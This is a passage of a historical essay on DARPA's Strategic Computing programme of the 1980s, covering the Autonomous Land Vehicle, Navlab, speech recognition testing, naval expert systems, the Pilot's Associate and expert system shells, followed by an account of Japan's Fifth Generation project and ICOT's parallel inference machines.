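| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, using vision for over 75% of the distance | 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h on average, using vision for 86% |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h, using vision throughout | 5 km at 10 km/h |
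| June 1986 | For 1986: 20 km at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h |
| November 1987 | For 1987: 10 km across country at 5 km/h | On a road: top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h, and up to 8 km/h around obstacles |

Leighty and Lane list shorter distances for some years but the same speeds. By either list, the vehicle had fallen behind by the middle of 1986. It first steered around obstacles that October, at a less formal review, and also reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch of road. It first combined speed and obstacle avoidance in a formal demonstration in November 1987, a year late, with plastic rubbish bins as the obstacles.

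A one-year delay is modest for research this difficult. But the requirements had changed too, so anyone who followed only the demonstrations would have seen one success after another. The June 1986 demonstration went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later. In November 1987 the vehicle had to reach a top speed of 20 km/h and average 10 km/h, and it did better than that.

### Rehearsals instead of experiments

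Kelly issued news releases and invited reporters to watch the vehicle run. A successful run gave Congress and the armed services a tangible result, but a failure could have damaged the whole programme. In December 1985 DARPA added a yearly review at which Martin had to preview the technology for the next demonstration.

Under this pressure, Martin carried out more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, including 60 runs over the entire track. (Roland and Shiman date the start of serious testing to January 1987, which must be wrong because it falls after the demonstration.) But these tests were mostly rehearsals, which could show only whether the vehicle would complete a course its engineers already knew. The schedule left little time for experiments with unproven methods, which could take weeks to set up and contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Yet Turk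 and colleagues, who worked on the vehicle, wrote that a failed test often taught them much more than a successful one.

Martin openly accepted the trade-off at a meeting with researchers in July 1985, where it proposed running one vehicle for university experiments and another for demonstrations. The demonstration vehicle "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives". The idea was sensible, but Martin was already too stretched to carry it out. An observer from BDM, the contractor that had hosted Conway's team, worried that Martin was cutting corners by using the flat-earth method. Advanced Decision Systems, which was writing planning software for the vehicle, had an obstacle-avoidance program so specialised that it worked only on roads, and the company could not even test it in a car park.

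The speed targets narrowed the research too. Martin had to set aside questions such as how best to separate an image into its parts, which are easier to study on a slow vehicle because the computer has more time for each picture. Chuck Thorpe, who led road-following research at Carnegie Mellon, feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the scientific goals and that researchers would become mere subcontractors.

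The demonstration schedule was one of several obstacles to using the vehicle as a test bed. Denver was a long way from most of the researchers. Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and Martin was not connected to the ARPANET until at least late 1987. Researchers would have needed a lot of help from Martin's staff to run their software there, and the staff were busy preparing for demonstrations.

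The engineers had seen part of this danger. Lowrie and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the first two demonstrations needed no major breakthroughs, but the 1986 and 1987 demonstrations did, especially in understanding images of natural terrain. They warned that the programme would become "shortsighted" unless research concentrated on general, long-range problems.

### Ohlander's plan and a second vehicle

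Ohlander had expected the demonstrations to crowd out experiments, and from the beginning he had paid for a smaller vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. He also admitted to "a hankering to just see what a university could do" with much less money. One of the two robots the university already owned, Terregator, followed paths in a Pittsburgh park but sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because the trunks had such sharp edges. The researchers had to mark the real paths with masking tape.

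In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon proposed building a better vehicle from a Chevrolet van. Two would cost less than $1.2 million. DARPA's computing office supported the idea partly because the Martin vehicle would draw the attention of reporters and Congress, so university researchers could try riskier methods without worrying that an occasional failure would bring bad publicity. Kelly resisted at first because he thought there was only enough money for one test vehicle. Budget cuts later reduced the order to a single van, called Navlab, which was running tests by early 1986. Its first runs were at 10 centimetres per second, with computers and graduate students on board.

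Ohlander also tried to protect research across the whole AI programme. In the summer of 1985, as he left DARPA, he began drafting a plan for a "New Generation System" in each area of AI, including vision, speech, language and expert systems. In each area, one contractor or team would build a complete working system, and the others would supply parts for it. The builders would not have to prepare public demonstrations, so they could experiment freely. About every two years, they would hand over the latest version to an application such as the land vehicle.

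DARPA never formally adopted the plan, but its AI managers organised their work along those lines and assigned the vision system to Carnegie Mellon. This arrangement worked poorly because different laboratories used incompatible hardware and programming languages, and software designed indoors usually performed badly outdoors. Carnegie Mellon's researchers soon found it easier to write what they needed themselves. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office in 1985, encouraged them to concentrate on Navlab and stop trying to combine other laboratories' work. Robert Simpson, Ohlander's successor, considered making cooperation a condition of funding but decided against it. The demonstrations had made it harder to get research onto the land vehicle, but removing them was not enough to combine separate research projects.

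### What the deadlines achieved

Kelly and Cooper had reason to believe in deadlines. Vision researchers had traditionally worked on small, self-contained problems and rarely combined their results in a working system. The land vehicle forced them to. The researchers and contractors had to agree, for example, on whether the vision software or the planning software should maintain the vehicle's model of its surroundings. Advanced Decision Systems wanted its planning software to control nearly everything, which would also have brought it more business. Carnegie Mellon argued for a more even division, and Martin eventually chose something close to that.

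Driving the vehicle also exposed faults that nobody would have found by studying each part separately. In early 1986 Martin installed a mechanism that turned the camera when the road curved. The steering software was already correcting for the same curve, so each adjustment made the other wrong, and the vehicle swung from side to side until it left the road. The engineers soon fixed the software, but they had to scrap the mechanism because its gears stripped under the 40-pound camera whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

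By 1987 the vehicle was much better. According to Simpson, Martin had become more willing to work with outside researchers once it discovered how hard the task was. From the summer of 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied a route planner, an obstacle detector and other software. Martin rebuilt the vehicle over the following winter with a new engine and chassis, then added faster computers that ran Unix. It also split the planning software into parts that were easier to replace.

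In August 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle to make the first autonomous cross-country drive based on sensor data. The vehicle chose its own route from a digital map and steered around gullies, bushes and rocks. According to the National Academies, it reached 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials over about the next year and completed about 75 per cent of its runs. These trials were also carefully staged. The vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the organisers chose routes without smaller ones. The results therefore do not show how it would have performed on unfamiliar ground.

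Participants remembered the project fondly at its 25th anniversary. FlightGlobal described it as a crash course for everyone involved, and as successful despite the vehicle's slow pace. Roland and Shiman are more critical, concluding that the vehicle stifled technology instead of advancing it. Their judgement fits 1985 better than 1987. The early deadlines gave Martin a working vehicle quickly, but the vehicle improved most after outside researchers began contributing software and running their own trials.

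### "Too much demo-driven"

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last formal demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that DARPA had set the demonstration requirements without regard to what the research could deliver. Martin therefore spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for the next demonstration.

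Kanade was not neutral, because his university had built the rival vehicle with money from the same programme. But his complaint agrees with what Martin proposed in July 1985 and with the warning the company's engineers published that year.

DARPA followed the panel's recommendations and quietly dropped the milestones. In the second phase, which began in March 1988, Martin would stop developing the vehicle and maintain it as a national test bed. Few researchers came, although the change should have suited them. Many preferred to collect images from the vehicle's sensors and take them back to their own labs. Some had never cared much about practical applications, and by then Carnegie Mellon had its own van.

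The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Keeping the test bed open would cost $3 to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for related research, which was hard to justify with so few users. The army was not eager to take over, since it had no requirement yet for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. Still, Leighty and Lane, who both worked for army organisations, described a partnership in which the army's tank and automotive command would adapt DARPA's technology for military use. But DARPA had conceived and paid for the vehicle, and it cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. Martin stopped work that winter.

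### Navlab as a comparison

Navlab later did much better. Its researchers sought out bad light and rough ground. One of the university's later systems, ALVINN, used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to imitate a human driver. By 1991 it had driven on roads at over 80 km/h, according to the National Academies. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks, so a team with a demonstration due every few months might well have avoided them.

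Martin's vehicle and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab came from the same programme in the same years, and both used a video camera and the same type of laser scanner. *Autonomous Land Vehicle Project at CMU* (Kanade, Thorpe and Whittaker, 1986) gave the team's goal as building vision and intelligence for a robot that could operate outdoors, while Martin's engineers described their project as "driven by" a series of demonstrations. The projects also differed in other important ways. Carnegie Mellon had years of experience with robots and a tradition of cooperation between its laboratories, and it kept working after Martin had to stop. A practical method of training larger neural networks had only recently appeared, and the National Academies attribute ALVINN's absence from Martin's vehicle to timing. The Navlab team also gave demonstrations. It showed its road-following system to DARPA officials in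 November 1986, and by 1991 it was receiving money from a new DARPA programme built around demonstrations.

Researchers in Munich had no DARPA schedule to meet, but they also gained speed by choosing a narrow task. In December 1986 they showed a self-driving van to Daimler-Benz, which was considering working with them. According to Dyna-Vision, the van had to accelerate to about 36 km/h along a painted line. The group later reached 100 km/h on the motorway, but its system did not detect obstacles, and shadows, puddles or dirt could confuse it.

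Navlab is therefore good evidence that researchers could take more risks, for less money, when a failure would not become news. It is weaker evidence that deadlines kept Martin from building a general vision system, because Carnegie Mellon's researchers still had none in 1991, when they reaffirmed that no single system could handle every kind of road.

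## Why some Strategic Computing targets were met, and how the programme ended

Besides the robot vehicle, DARPA's 1983 plan gave capabilities and dates for speech recognition, battle management for the navy, the Pilot's Associate for the air force, and a general-purpose expert system that every application was supposed to share. These four efforts drew on the same budget as the vehicle in the same years, but their results differed widely.

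| Effort | Target | How DARPA judged progress | Main user | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in heavy noise, in real time | From 1987, error rates on shared recordings | Builders of the other applications | About 6% errors with 1,000 words in 1989 |
| Naval battle management | Five expert systems for a fleet headquarters, and another system for a carrier | Naval staff tried prototypes on real data | Pacific Fleet | Two headquarters systems in full use by the late 1980s |
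| Pilot's Associate | A "virtual crew member" that fits in a cockpit and works in real time | Demonstrations in a simulator | Air force laboratory | Never entered service |
| General-purpose expert system | 30,000 rules, firing at 12,000 a second | Contractors' talks, about twice a year | Nobody in particular | Two incomplete products |

### Speech recognition gets a common score

DARPA had already stopped funding speech researchers once. Its Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, aimed at a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, reached that size, and its builders thought they had met the goal. But Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow artificial grammar, and none of the programme's systems could keep up with normal speech, so Heilmeier cancelled the follow-on work. He and the researchers had no good way to settle their disagreement,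 because each team had worked on its own task and nobody could fairly compare scores across tasks.

John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, made a similar complaint in 1969. He wrote that speech researchers' work had been "an experience, not an experiment", producing elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and yielded no sure knowledge.

In the autumn of 1986 DARPA's speech contractors met to plan a shared test. Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences like those a naval officer might put to a database of ships. Every team could develop its program on some of these recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) organised tests on others. LDC, a consortium that supplies speech data to researchers, lists rounds of tests in March and October 1987 and has sample output from another in October 1989. For the first meeting BBN, a computing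 company in Massachusetts, reported results on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers. The contractors also planned live tests, in which people at their laboratories would speak.

The scoring program lined up each system's output with the words actually spoken and counted the mistakes. The word error rate is

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken.

If someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the computer prints "show ships in the golf today", it has left out "all", replaced "gulf" with "golf" and added "today". That is three errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 50 per cent.

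This was an outside test, one whose tasks or scoring come from people who do not depend on the project. The contractors had a say in planning it, but the bureau had no speech recogniser of its own to promote. DARPA could now compare the teams' systems and track how they changed from year to year.

Speech researchers usually credit the approach to Charles Wayne, who ran DARPA's speech programme from 1988. Engineers who shared Pierce's doubts objected that measuring a hopeless project would not make it work, and some researchers felt they were being treated like first graders. But teams that had objected to being tested twice a year were later testing themselves every hour.

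Frequent scoring suited the speech researchers' methods. A speech recognition program first compared the sound with 48 basic speech sounds and silence, using statistics from earlier recordings. It then used statistics about which words tend to follow which. For example, "right" and "write" sound the same, but a collection of sentences might contain "turn right" hundreds of times and "turn write" never, so the program would choose "right" after "turn". Researchers could change one part of the program, rerun the test and see whether the error rate had fallen. They could also improve both sets of statistics by adding data, which faster computers made practical. Common scoring alone could not have given vision or expert systems these advantages.

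Progress was fast. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with a 5 per cent error rate. The Good Science Project describes this system as running in real time, but Roland and Shiman say it took ten times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it. By the autumn of 1989 the university's Sphinx system had an error rate of about 6 per cent on 1,000 words at close to real time.

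Roland and Shiman conclude that speech research exceeded the plan's numerical targets, and that by the end of the programme systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. The research may have exceeded the earlier targets, but other evidence makes this doubtful for the final ones. By Roland and Shiman's own account, DARPA's systems around 1990 still could not cope with noise, stress or natural grammar, and Wayne was aiming for 5,000 words by 1993. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, wrote that research had concentrated for several years on naval sentences and air-travel enquiries. DARPA's researchers had begun planning a large-vocabulary test, based on the *Wall Street Journal*, only within the previous year. A product called Dragon Dictate recognised 30,000 words, but it first had to adapt to its user and managed only 30 words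 a minute. For noisy conditions, Texas Instruments had installed a 200-word system in F-16 fighters for pilots to try by 1987, but this was well short of the 500-word target.

### A navy system that its users tested

The battle management project had no common score, but naval staff could judge for themselves whether it helped. Al Brandenstein, who managed the project for DARPA, set up a test room near the operations centre at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. Its computers received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Officers tried each prototype and told the developers what to change.

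The first of the five planned expert systems, FRESH, monitored which ships were ready for service and helped choose ships for assignments. The developers installed it in June 1986, and by 1987 the navy was using it routinely. It completed in 90 minutes tasks that had taken the staff about fifteen hours. Officers could ask it questions in English through IRUS, a BBN program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including naval terms. The Good Science Project counts IRUS as a success for speech recognition, but Roland and Shiman place it under natural language, which involves working out what a question means rather than recognising its sounds.

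Carnegie Mellon built the carrier's system, which went aboard the *Carl Vinson* for testing in early 1986. It could not work in real time, but it impressed the navy in exercises that May, so the ship took an improved version on a six-month tour. The researchers had no security clearances, and many did not want them, so they developed the system with invented data. Twice a year they sent it to a navy laboratory, which added real information and stripped out everything secret before returning it. The researchers never saw what the navy had put in or how the system used it.

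Work on the project's second headquarters system, CASES, which compared possible campaign strategies, started nearly a year late, and work on the other three had to wait until 1988. But by the late 1980s FRESH and CASES were fully operational, and the navy had made the project part of a larger command system. Roland and Shiman consider the project the most successful of Strategic Computing's original applications. The fall from fifteen hours to 90 minutes doesn't show that the resulting plans were better, only that they were produced faster. The navy's continued use of the system is stronger evidence, since the staff already had another way of doing the work.

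### A pilot's assistant

The air force was also interested in its application, the Pilot's Associate, and its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, supervised the project closely. Five expert systems were to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell. Both companies agreed to bear half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for a new fighter.

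In March 1988 Lockheed's team ran its version through a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers took 180 minutes to run the 30-minute mission, so the system needed to become six times faster. DARPA had expected this at that stage and was counting on better hardware by about 1990. McDonnell's team performed poorly.

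According to the Good Science Project, the air force was so pleased that it decided to prepare a system for real aircraft within three years, but Roland and Shiman say that DARPA ordered the change, to the shock of people on the project. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that DARPA do more to produce prototypes for use in the field, and by 1988 the agency was under pressure to show results. Carl Lizza, the air force officer who managed the project in Dayton, complained that his team lost its freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The engineers chose a more conservative design to reach real-time speed. The final version, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza found the behaviour of its cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

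Technical problems probably contributed to this as well as the new schedule. In 1991 Lizza and Sheila Banks, the chief engineer, wrote that the design had often required technology that did not exist, such as good methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling the pilot. The expert systems had separate objectives, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers made the advice more consistent by developing a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. But the system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the aircraft's position after them.

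The pilot's needs were also more demanding than the navy's, because a pilot in combat cannot wait 90 minutes for an answer and check it before acting, as a fleet planner can. Former DARPA managers Brachman, Gunning and Burke write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) that the robot vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". Researchers spent the next few decades working mostly on separate parts of intelligence, until DARPA tried again in the 2000s to combine them.

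### One expert system for every purpose

DARPA's hopes for a general-purpose expert system came from a medical program called MYCIN. Its developers had needed twenty person-years to write 475 rules. They then removed the medical knowledge and kept the part of the program that applied the rules, a "shell" into which a programmer could load rules about another subject. DARPA wanted a far more capable shell that all its applications could use.

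Ohlander received fifty proposals for work on expert systems. He chose Teknowledge to build the shell, and Conway insisted that he add a second company, IntelliCorp. Both were young firms with close ties to Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who had warned Congress about Japan. IntelliCorp had begun by selling genetics software and was running out of money in 1983, when it released a shell called KEE.

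IntelliCorp's contract, for about $1.3 million, listed almost everything that researchers had tried in expert systems. The new tool would acquire knowledge, plan, consider several hypothetical situations at once, and explain how it reached its conclusions. Other programs had done some of these things, but none had done them all. Teknowledge received $1.8 million for an equally ambitious system called ABE. Roland and Shiman think these were the best proposals DARPA had to choose from. If so, DARPA could have taken the weakness of the field as a warning.

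Allen Sears, a navy pilot with a doctorate in computer science, managed both contracts. He seldom visited the companies, but about every six months, often at a resort, their lead researchers and his other contractors presented their progress to him. The researchers had an unspoken rule against embarrassing one another in front of him, so a manager in his position had to look for signs of trouble, such as nervous speakers and bored listeners. Neither company had made a breakthrough by October 1986, when Sears asked for another $5.4 million for Teknowledge. DARPA renewed IntelliCorp's contract as well. Sears could point to some progress, but he had no test that could have shown how far the companies still were from a general-purpose system.

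The basic problem was that different tasks need different ways of reasoning. A shell built to diagnose disease can also help diagnose a faulty engine, because both tasks involve working back from symptoms to causes. But planning a naval campaign means finding a good sequence of actions while an opponent responds, and new rules will not make a diagnostic shell able to do that. Saul Amarel, Kahn's successor, considered a general-purpose expert system a contradiction in terms and gave the shells low priority.

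Putting the pieces together was also harder than the companies expected. ABE arrived late and lacked features that Teknowledge had promised. At IntelliCorp, the project leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part, and nobody made the parts work together. Teknowledge had also written ABE in LISP, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted its expert systems in the more widely used C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE into C.

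The navy's CASES began as a prototype in ABE, and Pilot's Associate developers used ABE to model and assemble their system. But the applications depended mainly on software that their builders wrote specifically for them. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work on ABE at Teknowledge, lowered his forecasts as the evidence came in. In 1987 he gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the plan's figure, and in 1992 he made no prediction about speed.

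### Budget cuts and a sceptic in charge

DARPA's computing budget had been shrinking since 1986, before most of these results were in. In December 1985, Congress had passed a law requiring automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit, rather than to punish AI researchers for missing their targets. President Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile defence programme, so the rest of the Pentagon had to cut more. The budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. The administration had asked for $142 million that year for Strategic Computing, but the programme had only $104 million available. DARPA's directors also favoured other projects, including a proposed aerospace plane that took $100 million in 1987.

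The programme's later cuts had more to do with its results. In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, replaced Amarel. He believed that machine intelligence was possible but researchers still lacked the ideas to produce it. He said that spending more on existing methods was like adding galley slaves to row to the moon. He preferred to wait until a field was already making progress and then back it. He had also argued in print that expert systems worked because people programmed them cleverly for narrow problems, rather than because they embodied any general principle of intelligence.

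Schwartz made contractors defend their projects. Fikes remembered each lead researcher standing alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall, with fifteen minutes to do so. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers brought figures on their progress, Schwartz told them he saw no new ideas. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He cut expert systems especially hard and refused to extend the contracts for the two shells.

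Yet Schwartz increased funding for speech research, where researchers were creating standard tests. This is good evidence that measured progress could protect a field from a sceptical funder, but it is not proof, since he also gave more to Navlab, partly because he respected Takeo Kanade. He also favoured parallel computing. He had helped design a parallel computer in New York, and at DARPA he moved money into the field from AI.

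### The programme disappears

Strategic Computing had no agreed end point. By the autumn of 1988 Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who became the agency's director the next year, was worried that the AI work would not produce a striking result at a time when Congress was paying closer attention. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computer projects, drafted a second plan to cover 1990 to 1995. He kept the pyramid and timelines of the 1983 plan but moved machine intelligence from its own layer into "software". DARPA never released the draft.

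The agency also stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988. When Fields testified at the budget hearings in March 1990, he did not mention the programme by name. Its projects and most of its funding continued, and he was protecting them by saying less about their original purpose.

High-performance computing gave the projects a new purpose. Scientists wanted much faster machines for predicting the weather, designing drugs and studying nuclear fusion. Squires's parallel computers suited such work, and several agencies joined DARPA in asking for money. The High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991. Squires no longer needed machines that could reason, and he now aimed for a computer that could carry out a trillion operations per second.

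Strategic Computing officially ended on 30 June 1993. That May, auditors working for Congress had criticised DARPA for concentrating on hardware and for buying mainly from two suppliers. They found the software still too primitive to make that hardware useful. Congress did not follow up by asking what had happened to the machine intelligence it had paid for.

Staff turnover made it easier to avoid the question, because the officials who had to explain the results were not the ones who had made the promises. Cooper, Kahn, Conway and Ohlander had all left by the end of 1985, and the computing office had three new directors in the next four years. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

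Cheaper commercial computers also mattered, mostly to the expert system companies. Many AI researchers had used expensive machines designed to run LISP. More powerful general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for those machines, which added to the pessimism about commercial AI. But cheaper computing cannot explain why the general-purpose shells and computer vision fell short. Although DARPA had expected more computing power to help both, researchers did not know what programs to run.

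Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection", because DARPA never managed to join its chips, computers, AI and applications into one system. This explanation fits the Pilot's Associate, whose parts gave conflicting advice, but it explains the other results less well. Speech researchers made steady progress on a problem they had separated from the rest. Battle management used some of DARPA's new software but succeeded without the parallel computers its developers had expected. The general-purpose shells had a more basic problem, because nobody knew how to build one that worked for every task.

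Roland and Shiman judge the spending more kindly, and think DARPA probably used the money at least as well as most government research programmes do. In 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. A later expert system, DART, helped the army plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people have claimed that DART alone repaid everything the programme spent on AI, though Roland and Shiman give no figures for this.

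They are harsher about how DARPA presented its work. They suspect that Strategic Computing was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", and argue that agencies learn to promise whatever Congress will pay for and then obscure their failures. They recommend that Congress require a formal review whenever it funds a project of this size. Such a review could have distinguished FRESH, which the navy was using every day, from the shells, and shown the next planners which 1983 forecasts had been reasonable.

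## How the Fifth Generation project came to be judged by its first announcement

Strategic Computing had ended quietly, but Japan's planners could not expect the same for the Fifth Generation project because they had published numerical targets before it began. When the project ended, critics compared its machines with promises that its defenders said it had never made.

### What the committee promised

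MITI, Japan's trade ministry, announced the project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, a 1983 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the project was to run alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The conference's keynote speech was the preliminary report of a committee that had been at work since 1979. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee, and the speech opens his *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1981).

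The committee belonged to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry. MITI's electronics policy division organised the committee's work, and its members included managers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and other manufacturers, as well as professors and government scientists. Part of the money came from bicycle-race betting, through a fund for promoting the machinery industry. In Japan the future funders helped to write the promises, whereas Cooper had to sell DARPA's plan to people outside his agency.

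JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) described computers that would understand speech, pictures and everyday language, reason from stored knowledge, and write some of their own programs. It projected that they would be widely used in the 1990s, raising productivity in offices, farming and fishing, saving energy, and helping an ageing society cope. It even reported "indications" that they might make Japan self-sufficient in food. It also set targets for the prototypes, which were to be completed in 1990.

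| Task | Interim target | Final target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accurate, at 30% or less of the human cost |
| Answering questions in specialist fields | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | 5,000 words, 10,000 rules |
| Typing from speech | Simple sentences, hundreds to thousands of words | 10,000 words, correcting the speaker's errors |
| Storing and finding pictures | 10,000 | 100,000 |
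| Playing the board game Go | Amateur 10th kyu (a casual player) | Amateur 1st dan (a strong club player) |

These applications would run on a machine that could carry out 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is one step in a syllogism, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal from the facts that he is a man and that men are mortal. The committee estimated that existing computers ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so it was asking for a machine at least a thousand times faster.

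The committee knew how far AI was from these applications. It wrote that work on language had not gone beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and that machine translation research had declined once the problem proved too difficult. It gave three reasons why AI was still impractical: researchers tended to be satisfied with solving a problem in principle, preparing the data and programs took a lot of labour, and computers designed for arithmetic were too slow at inference. The committee considered slow inference the most harmful of the three, which made a faster inference machine look like the remedy.

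That diagnosis was a guess. The best evidence that speed was the main obstacle would have been a translation program that worked well but slowly, and nobody had one. So by the committee's own account of the field, the application targets were overpromises. The speed target had better support, because chips were improving fast and many inferences can run at once.

The committee wanted ambitious targets but also warned against losing sight of cost. It allowed for changing the final targets midway and wrote that discovering early that an approach would fail was as important as success. It called the basic software, rather than the applications, the project's "nucleus".

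### How the promise became a threat

Foreign magazines repeated the Japanese numbers fairly accurately, though they tended to choose the largest ones. COMPUTE! (1983), an American home-computer magazine, said that an Apple II might manage about 100 LIPS and that the Japanese machines would reach up to a billion, but it omitted the lower figure of 100 million. A British article, *Generation Gap*, began with "Old men do not create revolutions" and reported that the new institute had £330 million to spend over ten years and that its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had chosen 40 scientists, all under 35.

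Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* did more to change how people understood the project. They thought it unlikely that Japan would succeed completely within ten years, but argued that even partial success could let it dominate the market. This was a reasonable warning about an uncertain technology, but it also meant that American officials could not safely ignore Japan just because its targets looked implausible. Feigenbaum worked in a field that stood to gain from their response.

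Other countries responded as well. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credits the project with prompting the American consortium MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT. Garvey (2020) writes in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* that the 1981 announcement set off a global AI arms race lasting more than a decade. Researchers in each country could now raise money by pointing to Japan's plans, so they had little reason to play those plans down. Sceptics were slower to publish. Unger's *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, which one reviewer praised for its portrait of "the panic felt in America and Europe", did not come out until 1987.

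The Japanese planners were partly responsible for this. JIPDEC's committee had recommended publicity abroad to prevent misconceptions and stimulate enthusiasm, but those aims conflict. A modest account of research into logic programming would have prevented more misconceptions, but it would have drawn fewer foreign visitors to a conference.

### What ICOT built

ICOT opened in April 1982. Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, had chaired the committee's group on basic theory. The institute concentrated on the idea he cared about most, which was to use logic as the common basis for a computer's hardware and software. It would build parallel machines to run logic programs, then write everything else on top of them.

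KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* divides the work into three stages: 1982 to 1984, 1985 to 1988 and 1989 to 1992. In the first, ICOT developed basic techniques, mostly on existing computers. It also designed the personal sequential inference machine (PSI), a workstation that carried out one inference at a time and let researchers write logic programs before the parallel hardware was ready. The second stage produced small and medium-sized parts of the system, and in 1988 ICOT demonstrated parallel inference. The third stage was for complete prototypes and ran a year longer than planned.

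JIPDEC's committee had wanted strict reviews every three or four years. It named six types of machine as candidates and expected the researchers to cut the list to three in the middle stage and one or two in the last. ICOT did narrow its work in this way. According to Bibel, a German computer scientist who had known Fuchi since 1979, it dropped some less central topics for good reasons. But it left the choice of applications so late that an enthusiastic visitor could still influence it eight years into the project. Bibel visited early in 1990, while ICOT was settling its plans for the final stage, and pressed for automated theorem proving, which means having a computer find proofs.

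The main language, KL1, shows what ICOT gained and gave up by choosing parallel machines. A conventional logic programming language such as Prolog tries one rule and, if it fails, goes back and tries another. This search is hard to divide among hundreds of processors, because one may have to undo work that others have already used. In KL1, each rule has a condition called a guard. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a programmer writes one rule for when the first number is at least as large as the second, and another for the reverse. Once a guard holds, the machine commits to that rule and never reconsiders it. If another processor is still calculating one of the numbers, the rule waits.

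Programmers could therefore spread work over many processors without scheduling every step by hand. But KL1 dropped the automatic search through alternatives that had helped make logic programming attractive for AI, so anyone who wanted it had to program it. Bibel admits that KL1 is not a pure logical language but thinks it was the best compromise available.

ICOT designed its parallel inference machines, or PIMs, to run KL1. Besides the 512-processor model, the IPSJ Computer Museum describes one with 256 processors. ICOT's researchers wrote an operating system for the machines, PIMOS, in about 133,000 lines of KL1, as well as a database system, a language for representing knowledge and a theorem prover. PIMOS answered an objection from many computer scientists, who had doubted that a logical language could efficiently keep track of the things that change all the time in an operating system,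 such as which programs are running, because logic deals most naturally with facts that stay true.

Bibel also reports that some programs came close to "linear speed-up", meaning that doubling the number of processors nearly halved their running time. This was far from guaranteed, since processors often waste time waiting for one another.

### A hundred million inferences a second

According to Bibel, the machines reached 100 million LIPS when running KL1. That was the bottom of the range announced in 1981 and a tenth of the figure in COMPUTE!, but a thousand times JIPDEC's estimate for the best machines of the time. Most of the gain came from using many processors. With 256 or 512 processors, each averaged only about 200,000 to 400,000 LIPS, or two to four times JIPDEC's estimate.

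This was an engineering success, and Bibel counts it as one of the core milestones that ICOT met. It is much weaker evidence that the machines were useful, partly because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. Checking every combination of 30 facts, at one inference each, takes about three hours at 100,000 LIPS and eleven seconds at 100 million. But each extra fact doubles the work, so in three hours the machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only 40 facts.

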